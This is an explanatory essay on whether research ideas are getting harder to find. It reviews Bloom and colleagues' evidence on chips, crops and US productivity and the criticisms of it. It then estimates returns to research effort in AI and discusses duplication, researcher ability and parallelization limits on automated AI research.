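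| Cotton yields, seed research, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 3.4% | about 2 |
| US total factor productivity, 1930s–2000s | about 20-fold | 41-fold | 5.1% | a little over 3 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, but chips have by far the lowest β. Each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by only about 13%, while each doubling of US TFP lowered it by about 90%. The total decline in chips was large because density doubled more than 20 times. With λ at 1, the return to research effort (r) is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy, so research productivity can fall a lot even where the return is high. Bloom and colleagues use this difference to explain why companies increased chip research so quickly.

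### Whether percentages are the right yardstick

The economist Brad DeLong thinks it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he points out that after 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first. He is not surprised that such a large gain should take 25 times as many researchers, the figure he uses. In a second note, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he accepts that research is getting harder when progress is measured in percentages, but asks why that should be the benchmark.

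The same data can show research productivity rising or falling, depending on whether growth is measured in transistors added or in percentage terms. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, estimate that the number of transistors on a chip was growing about 1.2 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. There were 18 times as many researchers in 2014, so each was about 64,000 times as productive in transistors added, but one eighteenth as productive in percentage terms.

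Guzey and his co-authors also accuse Bloom and his co-authors of switching scales. Bloom's paper measures medical progress in years of life because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years. Crop yields have also risen in a straight line, but the paper measures their growth in percentages. Guzey and his co-authors suggest a third scale for medicine, on which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. On that scale, medical research became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006. However, if each extra year takes more ideas, extending life is still getting harder, even if finding ideas is not.

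Bloom and his co-authors replied in a September 2021 statement, which Guzey and colleagues print with their essay. They say they focus on exponential growth because it has underpinned rising living standards for more than a century. They add that if a field needs exponentially growing research just to improve linearly, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

The reply is convincing for crops. If yields rise by the same number of bushels every year while seed research grows at least sixfold, each researcher adds at most a sixth as many bushels as before. Research productivity falls whether yield growth is measured in bushels or in percentages. The same is true of the US economy, where Guzey and his co-authors themselves find that TFP has grown linearly since 1950.

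For chips, where β is below 1, whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on the scale used to measure progress. Jones points out that people's productivity has risen far less than the number of transistors they use, which is one reason to prefer percentages.

Another criticism, which an OECD discussion attributes to Kressel, is that transistor density captures only part of what chip research achieves. Much of that research aims at energy efficiency, for example, so counting the research without its results would make researchers look less productive than they are. Kressel thinks overall progress remains robust. The same discussion cites Clancy's review of the agricultural evidence, which broadly supports Bloom's findings on crops.

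A broader measure would have to show much faster progress to reverse the result for chips. When Bloom and his co-authors used the semiconductor industry's productivity growth instead of transistor density, they still found that research productivity fell at least 5-fold. They argue that research effort in their data typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so a better measure of progress would need to show growth rates doubling just as often to offset it. Underestimating growth by the same amount every year would not change their conclusion.

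### Whether the paper counts the right researchers

A post on the blog Nintil raises doubts about which companies belong in the chip data, including whether Broadcom ever produced a chip that appeared on the Moore's Law chart. It also suggests that some companies may have become worse at research, in which case ideas would not necessarily be harder to find.

Guzey and colleagues show how several such doubts could add up. They start with the 18-fold increase in researchers and exclude research unrelated to semiconductors, as Bloom and colleagues also tried, which leaves an 8-fold increase. They then suppose that chip density's share of semiconductor research has halved since the 1970s, as work on solar cells, sensors and other products grew, which leaves a 4-fold increase. If the average researcher also became a quarter as productive because the most talented people moved into software, there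 would be no increase. Finally, if aging companies became half as good at developing ideas and getting them into production, chip ideas would have become twice as easy to find.

They think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant, and they offer the exercise to show that the estimate is fragile. The first adjustment uses a measurement from the chip industry, but the others are assumptions. Bloom and his co-authors reply by asking whether anyone really believes that the world had as many constant-quality researchers working on Moore's Law in 1975 as in 2005.

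Even if research productivity has declined because recruits are less talented and companies are slower, rather than because ideas are harder to find, a company that wanted faster progress would still get less from each researcher it hired. The cause matters more for deciding how to respond. Guzey and his co-authors suspect that scientific institutions may be at fault, and if so, they would rather reform them than keep spending more on them.

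Researchers also benefit from discoveries in other fields, which a count of researchers in their own field doesn't include. The method treats this help as part of research productivity. Bloom and colleagues argue that leaving this help out of measured research effort would exaggerate the decline only if it had grown more slowly than the effort they measured.

### Whether new fields make up for old ones

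Progress could slow in every established technology without slowing overall, because people keep inventing new ones. Guzey and his co-authors point out that an economist working a century or two ago would have studied mechanical gears or electromechanical relays. Even if relays had become extremely hard to improve, the economist would have learned nothing from that about transistors. Bloom agrees that individual fields are bound to slow down. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that the question is whether enough new fields appear to offset this.

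Bloom and his co-authors therefore rely on TFP for the whole economy. Guzey's criticism is strongest here, because TFP can fall while technology improves. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its real income per person had doubled.

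TFP also reflects recessions, management and how well an economy allocates labor and capital, and it misses much of the value of free products. When readers switched from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to Wikipedia, they gained a much larger encyclopedia, but economic statistics recorded a loss of sales.

This is a good reason to distrust the 41-fold figure and the β of about 3, but probably not the direction of the change. Research effort is 20 times what it was in the 1930s, so if research productivity had stayed constant, true growth would now be 20 times as fast. An economy that grew by 1% a year in the 1930s would now have to grow by 20%.

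Guzey and colleagues illustrate how much the statistics miss by asking readers who earn $200,000 whether they would give up half their salary to keep the internet. If everyone would, and the internet had therefore doubled real incomes over 30 years without appearing in the statistics, yearly growth would be only about 2.3 percentage points higher than measured. That error would be enormous, but still far too small to make research productivity constant.

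Guzey and his co-authors do not defend constant research productivity either. They doubt that anyone believes doubling research effort would double economic growth. They quote a 2018 interview in which Romer himself said that Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns.

### Whether ideas fail to reach the market

Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag, Jack Liang, Peter Schott and Nikolas Zolas (2025) accept that growth has become harder to achieve but dispute that ideas have become harder to find. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they link census records of US firms to patent filings and compare each firm's patents with its research spending. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977. The ratio varies too much for Fort and her co-authors to be confident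 it has risen, but they find no sign of the decline that Bloom's account would suggest.

Firms could have maintained this ratio by patenting less important inventions. Fort and her co-authors checked for this by counting breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The top 5% by this measure include patents for the telephone, the typewriter and frozen foods. Firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as they did in 1977. But the average patent has become less valuable to investors, judging by how much a company's share price moves when the company receives a patent.

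Asterisk concludes that companies are inventing as well as ever but that markets have become worse at rewarding them. A better seed, for example, does not raise yields if farmers never buy it. Decker and colleagues found that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. Akcigit and Ates attribute most of a related decline in competition to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. *Pro-productivity policies in the US* (2025) cites evidence both that innovation has declined and that resources now move less readily to the firms that use them best.

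The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fort and her co-authors count inventions while Bloom and his co-authors measure percentage improvements. If a field has ten times as many researchers and patents as before, but its technology improves at the same percentage rate, then patents per researcher have not changed, but each patent contributes a tenth as much to that rate. Either poor markets or a technology that has become harder to improve could explain this.

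The fall in the stock-market value of patents does not distinguish between these explanations. The rise in breakthrough patents is evidence against the idea that inventions have become trivial, but a patent can influence many later ones without improving any product much.

Chips are a better test, because a chipmaker can set a new density record without winning market share from anyone. Weak competition could help explain why national productivity grows slowly, but it would not easily explain why each doubling of density takes so many more researchers. The chip data are also more relevant than the national data to AI laboratories, which likewise measure technical progress directly.

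### What a constant number of researchers could achieve

The Progress Forum essay *Draft for comment* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone does not imply stagnation. Growth can continue as long as research effort keeps growing, and even constant effort would bring some progress.

The Jones equation gives a rough estimate of how much the researchers added after 1971 contributed to chip density. Density rose more than a millionfold by 2014. If chip companies had kept their research staff at its 1971 size, density would have risen about a thousandfold with β at 0.2 and λ at 1, or about ten thousandfold with λ at 0.5 and β correspondingly lower. Either way, the added researchers made chips at least a hundred times as dense as they would otherwise have been, even though the average researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell 18-fold.

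The US economy would gain much less from constant research effort because its β is much higher. With β at 3.4 and λ at 1, TFP growth that started at 1.5% a year would halve in about 20 years. After a century, TFP would be about 1.7 times its original level, compared with about 4.5 times if research effort grew fast enough to sustain 1.5% growth.

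## Returns to research effort measured in AI

The return to research effort (r) is about 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the US economy, if the duplication exponent (λ) is 1. Most estimates for AI fall between these, at or somewhat above 1. When r is 1, a technology improves in the long run by the same factor as the increase in research effort behind it. The AI estimates come from short, patchy records, and most of their ranges include values above and below 1.

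### Dividing two growth rates

The simplest way to estimate the returns to research effort (r) is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) by the growth rate of research effort (S). Both rates have to be logarithmic, so that two doublings count as twice as much growth as one. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, their growth rates are ln 3 (about 1.10) and ln 2 (about 0.69), which gives an r of about 1.58. This means efficiency doubles about 1.6 times each time effort doubles. Using ordinary percentages (200% and 100%) would give an r of 2, which is too high.

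The result is exact only if progress runs at a steady pace, where "pace" means the growth rate of A. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation and following them over time gives:

growth rate of the pace = λ × growth rate of S − β × growth rate of A

When the pace is constant, the left side is zero and r equals the ratio of the two growth rates. The ratio understates r when the pace is rising and overstates it when the pace is falling. If effort triples every year, the difficulty exponent (β) is 1, and the pace rises by 10% a year, the true r is only about 0.09 higher than the ratio. Erdil and colleagues warn that the error can be larger when λ is small, because a field with small exponents takes a long time to settle into steady growth.

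The division also gives an estimate of r whether or not research effort caused the progress. If efficiency and laboratory staff had both tripled every year for unrelated reasons, the method would still give an r of 1.

### Chess engines and other software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho produced the first estimates for several kinds of software in 2024. Their best data came from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers measure the gain in playing strength from each update. Erdil and colleagues converted chess ratings into computing time, counting about 99 extra Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They found an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15 (a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1).

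For four other fields, they had only author counts, as a measure of effort, and an average rate of improvement over several years. They started from a wide range of plausible values for r and narrowed it using that average. A single average cannot show whether the Jones equation fits a field at all, and the result depends partly on the starting range. The table gives the central values for these four fields as Forethought lists them.

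| Field | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | Computing time for a given playing strength | 0.83 | Roughly 0.5 to 1.1 (95% interval) |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints) | Solving problems | 1.1 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Computer vision | Computing power to train a model | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile) |
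| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of experience needed to learn a task | 1.6 | Not significantly above 1 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | Solving problems | 3.5 | Not significantly above 1 |

Epoch AI, where all three researchers worked, gives the most weight to the chess result because its data are the best. But a chess engine is a poor proxy for a language model that takes months to train. Computer vision is a closer match, since researchers in both fields train large neural networks, but its estimate is based on one data point.

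### Adjustments for capabilities and hardware

Eth and Davidson start from these results and adjust them for what they think the efficiency figures miss. They give most weight to the value of 1.4 for computer vision, and mention a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI that suggested r is at least as high for language models. As a rough check, they look at algorithms in general. In one study, the typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That would put r at about 4, but they warn that this figure should be taken with "an especially large grain of salt".

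Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r for two reasons. First, developers also improve models after the main training run and find ways to run them faster, and these gains multiply the gains in training efficiency. They think including these gains could as much as double r. Second, new capabilities that efficiency figures do not capture could plausibly double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4.

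Finally, Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if the supply of computing hardware stopped growing. This would limit experiments and also remove a source of easy discoveries, because each increase in computing power has let researchers test methods at a scale that was previously impossible. They therefore lower their range to about 0.5 to 2, which moves its geometric midpoint from 2 to 1.

These adjustments are judgments, and each is about as large as the differences between the fields in the table. The final range also does not settle the main question, because it includes values of r that imply opposite outcomes. If AI systems did all the research on fixed hardware and λ were 1, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the previous one at an r of 0.5, but about 30% less time at an r of 2.

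### Newer estimates from published research

Newer figures have replaced the 2024 estimates for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 analysis of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r in that analysis lie between 1.2 and 1.9, broadly similar to the 2024 value for computer vision. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1.

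Ho and Whitfill also estimated the two exponents separately. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would immediately multiply the pace of progress by about 2.6. Researchers would be making one another considerably more productive, and duplication would hardly matter. More likely, the data provide little information about either exponent alone.

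Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent a sharp acceleration if AI systems took over all AI research, but they call the evidence preliminary. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Eth and Davidson, so it is not an independent check on the earlier Forethought argument.

### A calibration for the leading laboratories

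The estimates that count authors leave out the computing power those authors use. Cunningham and colleagues include it by combining three inputs into one measure of research effort: people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems as research assistants.

They weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a laboratory that spends its money well will get the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each input. If salaries make up a third of its costs, 1% more staff then raises its research effort by about a third of 1%. For a laboratory that uses only people and experiment compute, the formula is:

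growth rate of effort = salary share × growth rate of staff + computing share × growth rate of experiment compute

If salaries are a third of spending, staff doubles every year and experiment compute grows 3.3-fold a year, then effort grows about 2.8-fold a year. This corresponds to a continuous rate of ⅓ × 0.69 + ⅔ × 1.19, or about 1.03 a year.

For their calibration, Cunningham and his co-authors assume that staff triples every year. They assume the same for experiment compute, because the world's total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the exact spending shares, but they make no difference when both inputs grow at the same rate. For algorithmic progress, Cunningham and his co-authors use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that efficiency triples every year. The result is:

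r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The third input could change this answer. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI systems on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and his co-authors leave this growth out because they think such computing is still a small part of spending, and because their figure for progress dates from 2024.

Even a small input could matter if it grows this fast. If it averaged 5% of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year while the other inputs tripled, total effort would grow about 3.6-fold. Efficiency would have to grow by the same factor to keep r at 1. If efficiency only tripled, r would be 0.86.

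A laboratory could avoid the problem of weights by adjusting its total research spending for the rise in the prices it pays. Bloom and colleagues did something similar when they divided research budgets by wages. But wages are a poor guide to the prices AI laboratories pay, because computing power gets cheaper every year while researchers do not. The laboratories also have not published the spending figures this method requires.

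### How much the answer depends on its inputs

The neat result of 1 depends on the choice of two uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress:

- Ho and colleagues (2024) put it at a factor of 3 a year for pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text.
- Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put it at 2.5 for the largest pretraining runs and 1.5 for small ones.
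- Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put it at 3.5 for the whole process of developing a model.
- Ho (2026) puts it at 10 for the whole process.

Chan and his co-authors use a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, which is equivalent to a factor of 6.3 a year.

Estimates of staff growth vary less. Epoch AI found that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold each year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and Wu (2025) found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024.

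If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year and effort triples, r is only slightly above 1:

r = ln 3.5 / ln 3 = 1.25 / 1.10 = 1.14

If efficiency improves tenfold and effort only doubles, r is almost three times as high:

r = ln 10 / ln 2 = 2.30 / 0.69 = 3.3

The table gives the results for other combinations.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | r if effort doubles every year | r if effort triples every year |
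|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 6.3-fold (Chan and colleagues) | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10-fold (Ho, 2026) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

If the measure of effort should include experiment compute, the first column is less likely to apply than the second, because computing power has more than doubled each year. Even in the second column, r ranges from 0.8 to 2.1.

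Even a single estimate of progress leaves a wide range of values for r. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power required for training plausibly halved every five to 14 months, equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement in efficiency each year. If effort triples every year, r could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, before accounting for uncertainty about effort.

The estimates of progress and effort also cover different work. The threefold figure describes pretraining, but the staff counts include people who work on later stages of training and on products. If their work also improves models, counting them but not their results will understate r. The tenfold figure covers more of the process, so it matches the staff counts better, but it depends on the computing power used to train recent models, which developers rarely disclose. Cunningham and his co-authors warn that such figures are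 uncertain for models released since 2024.

Epoch AI measured training efficiency from 2012 to 2023, whereas the staff figures begin in 2022. If research effort grew more slowly before 2022 than after, dividing the earlier efficiency growth by the later staff growth underestimates r.

Staff counts also include people who do little to improve a laboratory's algorithms, such as the salespeople, lawyers and support staff it hires when it launches a popular product. Suppose total staff tripled each year but the number of researchers only doubled. With salaries at a third of research spending and experiment compute tripling, effort would grow 2.6-fold a year instead of threefold, and r would be 1.14 instead of 1. The correction is modest because computing power makes up most of the spending. If people were the only input, r would be 1.6.

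Counting authors has a similar problem. Chan and colleagues point out that defining a field too narrowly biases r unless the number of people left out has grown at the same rate as the number counted.

### People and computing power grew together

An r of 1 in the calibration by Cunningham and his co-authors measures the return to raising all research inputs together, so it does not imply that doubling the number of researchers, with no extra computing power, would double efficiency in the long run.

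The spending shares give a rough estimate of the return to researchers alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If that share reflects how much people contribute, the return to researchers is a third of the total return, or about 0.33. Permanently doubling the number of researchers would then leave efficiency about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26), whereas doubling both researchers and computing power would leave it 100% higher.

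This figure assumes that laboratories divide their budgets well and that the shares would stay the same after the change. The historical growth rates alone cannot show whether 0.33 or 1 is closer to the truth, because staff and computing power both roughly tripled each year. Giving all the credit to either one would produce an r of 1 for that input alone.

For this reason, Chan and colleagues think the published estimates may be too high for a future in which computing power grows slowly. Some of the measured software gains may come from methods that help only in very large training runs, although cheaper experiments might partly offset this.

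For a similar reason, Epoch AI does not regard its own estimates as strong evidence that software could keep accelerating by itself.

### Whether training efficiency is the right output

Almost all the AI estimates measure progress by the computing power needed to train a model. This measure is useful because it is a single number that people can track for years, but it covers only part of what researchers do. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates of r leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better ways for a model to use software tools. A complete measure might show faster progress and hence a higher r.

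The measure matters even more for predictions about automated research, which depend on how efficiently AI systems run. More efficient training lets a laboratory train a more capable model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers that improvement is equivalent to. Chan and his co-authors assume for simplicity that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but they call this "potentially questionable".

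The assumption that a model trained with twice the effective computing power is worth two researchers could be wrong in either direction. The model might be only slightly better at research, or it might produce an idea that no number of weaker models would have found.

Falling prices suggest that models have quickly become more efficient to run. Chan and his co-authors cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, and the range is too wide to yield a useful value of r. No published estimate yet combines training and running costs in one measure of progress.

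The reinforcement learning result in the 2024 study has the same limitation. It measures how much experience a program needs to learn a task, not the computing power needed to train or run it. An r of 1.6 in that field therefore does not show that automated research would accelerate there, even though it is above 1.

### Why the two exponents remain unknown

When growth is steady, researchers can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so an r of 1 could mean that both exponents are 0.3 or that both are 1. Erdil and colleagues calculate that estimating all three unknowns in the Jones equation (λ, β and the constant θ) takes at least four measurements of the technology, and more if progress is noisy.

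Erdil and his co-authors also give a rule for how much information is lost when effort and technology rise together. If the logarithms of effort and technology have a correlation of c, each observation is worth only 1 − c² of an independent one for telling the exponents apart. In Bloom's data on the US economy, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations. When they fitted the equation to those data, they estimated λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51). The ratio of λ to β was much more certain, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), assuming λ was positive.

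Language models have a much shorter history, and their developers have increased staff and computing power every year. Unless this effort falls or suddenly jumps, researchers will be able to estimate β for AI only relative to λ.

The Jones equation may not hold in AI. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested such models on technologies that improve by a few percent a year. AI researchers have been tripling efficiency each year, and automated research could be faster still. The equation also implies that unlimited labor would produce unlimited progress at once, which is impossible because some problems have to be solved in sequence. And r cannot stay above 1 forever, since there must be a physical limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do.

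### What a return near 1 would mean

If r is 1, AI research has become much less productive even though AI has kept improving quickly. Suppose efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Each unit of effort then adds a third as much to the rate of improvement as it did a year earlier, so research productivity falls by about 67% a year, compared with 6.8% a year for computer chips.

Most of this difference arises because AI algorithms have improved much faster than chips. The difference is smaller when measured per doubling of the technology. When r and λ are both 1, research productivity in AI halves each time efficiency doubles. Research productivity in chips fell by about 13% for each doubling of chip density, and in the US economy it fell by about 90% for each doubling of total factor productivity. On this measure, ideas get harder to find faster in AI than in chips, but more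 slowly than in the economy as a whole.

Laboratories would then have kept up the pace only by increasing their effort as fast as their algorithms improved. If they stopped increasing effort and β were 1, efficiency that had been tripling every year would improve about 2.1-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second. After five years it would be about 6.5 times its starting level, less than half the level it would reach if β were 0.5.

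## What is lost when many researchers work at the same time

If a laboratory hires a thousand people this month, how much faster it moves next month depends only on the duplication exponent (λ). Knowing that the return to research effort (r) is near 1 isn't enough to predict this. The table shows the initial effect of a sudden tenfold increase in the number of researchers in a field.

| λ | Pace of progress with ten times the researchers | Contribution of the average researcher | Headcount needed to double the pace |
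|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 18% of its earlier level | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 56% | 2.5 times |

Despite its name, λ reflects more than duplicated work. New recruits may be less able than existing researchers, and some steps in research cannot begin until others have finished. These problems need different remedies, since a shared list of who is working on what would reduce duplication but would not make an experiment finish sooner.

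Existing figures for λ do little to narrow the range. Bloom and colleagues simply assumed 1. Erdil and colleagues estimated 1.33 for the US economy, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, which covers every row of the table and the possibility that extra researchers slow progress. The Forethought interviews imply much lower values, from 0.1 to 0.44, but these concern a sudden expansion inside one company. The economists' figures come from gradual growth across whole fields, so the two sets need not agree.

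### Duplicated work

A country that doubles its workers, machines and land can produce at least twice as much, because it can do everything twice. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that the same isn't guaranteed for research. A second factory makes more cars, but a second copy of a blueprint adds almost nothing because everyone can already use the first.

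Researchers sometimes discover the same thing independently, which has led to famous disputes. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. In AI, several people worked out backpropagation independently between the 1960s and the 1980s. These cases show that even very capable people duplicate each other's work, but the wasted effort is hard to measure because researchers who learn that someone has beaten them often drop the project and leave no record of it. A second discovery may also have some value, because it confirms the first and can add something useful, such as Leibniz's notation, which mathematicians still use.

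A simple model shows how the loss grows with the size of a field. Suppose there are 100 equally promising directions and each researcher independently picks one at random. On average, ten researchers will cover between nine and ten directions, so they will duplicate little work. A hundred researchers will cover about 63. A thousand will cover almost all 100, and another thousand will add almost nothing. In this model, λ is about 0.95 with ten researchers, 0.58 with a hundred and close to zero with a thousand. A value of λ measured in a small field could therefore be far too high for a large one.

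Coordination helps up to a point. If there were 100 research directions and someone assigned them, 100 researchers could cover them all. Competing laboratories that keep their methods secret cannot coordinate this way, so each may spend months on an approach that a rival has already found useless. But even perfect coordination would not give the thousandth researcher anything to do unless someone found more directions or divided the existing ones into smaller tasks.

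AI systems could make duplication worse. If a hundred copies of one model all favored the same 20 directions, they would cover about 20 instead of 63. Trammell considers this a severe limitation of current models, whose biases are closely correlated across copies. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

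### Less able recruits

A growing field also has to recruit people who would otherwise have done something else. If the people best suited to research joined first, average ability falls as the field expands, even if nobody duplicates work. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

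The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, according to census records combined with a government survey of college graduates. This count includes scientists and engineers who report doing research and development (R&D). The share of college graduates in research has fallen, so the growth came from many more people going to college.

Neither data set measures ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. In their model, people choose whether to go to college and whether to become researchers according to what suits them best. New researchers are weaker than existing ones only if the people who gain most from choosing research also tend to be the best at it. To test this, Ekerdt and Wu look at people who change jobs, since they were probably close to choosing the other job already. People who leave research earn less than researchers who stay, which suggests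 that researchers with the weakest attachment to the field are below average. The spread of earnings among graduates has also widened since 1960, as one would expect if colleges had started admitting people with a wider range of ability.

The expansion of college education accounts for most of the estimated fall in researchers' ability. The choice between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised their average ability, because a smaller share of graduates went into research.

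The share of the decline in research productivity explained by falling researcher ability depends on how large the decline is. In the simplest version of the Jones model, long-run growth is inversely proportional to the difficulty exponent (β). Ekerdt and Wu find that correcting for ability makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which means that β is about 46% lower. On their figures, nearly half of the diminishing returns that earlier studies attributed to ideas getting harder to find came from weaker researchers. But a 49% fall in ability over 57 years is only about 1.2% a year, and Bloom and colleagues found that US research productivity fell by 5.1% a year over a longer period. Falling ability explains slightly less than a quarter of that decline. The estimate has also changed between drafts. In May 2024, Ekerdt and Wu wrote that the correction "more than doubles" predicted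 growth.

The effect on λ is large. If the research workforce triples as a share of all workers and the average researcher becomes half as able, total research ability rises only about 1.5-fold, which is what a λ of about 0.4 would produce before any duplication. Duplication compounds the loss. If duplication alone would make λ 0.7, the two together would make it 0.28, and ten times as many researchers would not quite double the pace of research.

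Ekerdt and Wu (2026) provide later evidence from scores on a military aptitude test, rather than pay, for two generations of Americans. Among people who became scientists and engineers, the younger generation's scores were lower and more spread out. Other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 1990s also produced work with about 13% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. The gap was about 30% for those who started in the 2000s and 43% for the 2010s. Ekerdt and Wu caution that newer inventors may have less experience, or may need longer to learn what is already known in their field.

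Unlike the rising difficulty of research, the decline in researchers' average ability stops once research no longer takes a growing share of workers. That may be a long way off in AI, where the leading laboratories double or triple their staff every year.

AI laboratories differ from national economies, however, and a field's growth can also raise its average ability. High pay attracts talented people from physics, finance and other professions who might not have considered the field when it was small and obscure. A large laboratory can also match people to problems more closely than a small one where everyone has to do a bit of everything. Ekerdt and Wu's result for college graduates shows that average ability can rise while the number of researchers grows, if the pool they come from grows faster.

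Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, think AI companies effectively cannot get much better employees by paying more. They picture a future laboratory with 4,000 researchers and engineers, of whom about 300 have worked in AI for a long time. It might employ a fifth of the best thousand people on Earth, but most of its staff would be more like typical technology workers. Higher pay could attract more of the best thousand from rival laboratories, but that would not make the field as a whole more capable.

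### Steps that have to follow one another

Even if researchers were equally able and never duplicated one another's work, they could still be less productive when working at the same time, because some steps in research have to come before others. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers they hire, the factory will not be twice as productive in ten minutes. The engineers have to identify possible improvements, make them and test them, and they will probably have to do this several times before the factory works much better.

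The Jones equation does not include this limit. If λ were 0.5 at every scale, a trillion times as many researchers would progress a million times as fast, finishing a year's work in about half a minute. Trammell finds such extrapolations implausible.

He proposes adding what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let people divide up research, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. One example is an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once without stopping the production line. Another is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel.

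Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 AI researchers at once and has useful work for all of them. Each year, the number it can run grows tenfold, but better tools only double the number it has useful work for. After three years, it can run a million AI researchers but has useful work for only 8,000. Adding more would achieve nothing until the tools improved.

This could change the outcome if AI systems did all AI research and each improvement let them run more copies on the same chips. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

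- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the Jones model's predictions still hold, including an intelligence explosion where the model predicts one.
- If it improves faster than the technology being researched, but more slowly than research inputs grow, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

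An explosion on fixed hardware therefore still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough to guarantee one. Whether it happens also depends on how easily researchers can find better ways to work in parallel, which hardly anyone has studied.

Trammell identifies two reasons why AI research cannot all happen at once. First, training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not necessarily shorten each one. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. A laboratory could not avoid the problem by trying everything, because even if each adjustable number in a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be far too many possible models to store, let alone test.

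Some work that people do in sequence could be done in parallel. SkyPilot, whose software runs AI jobs across many computers, gave 16 graphics processors to an AI agent that was improving a small model's training program. The agent tested six model sizes at once and picked the best, instead of trying them one at a time. It took about 8 hours to reach a result that would have taken 72 hours in a simulated run with one experiment at a time. Sixteen times the hardware brought a ninefold speed-up, an exponent of about 0.8. The result is encouraging, but SkyPilot has a product to promote, and the test involved many experiments under one researcher. Sixteen agents might have done less well, because they would also have had to coordinate.

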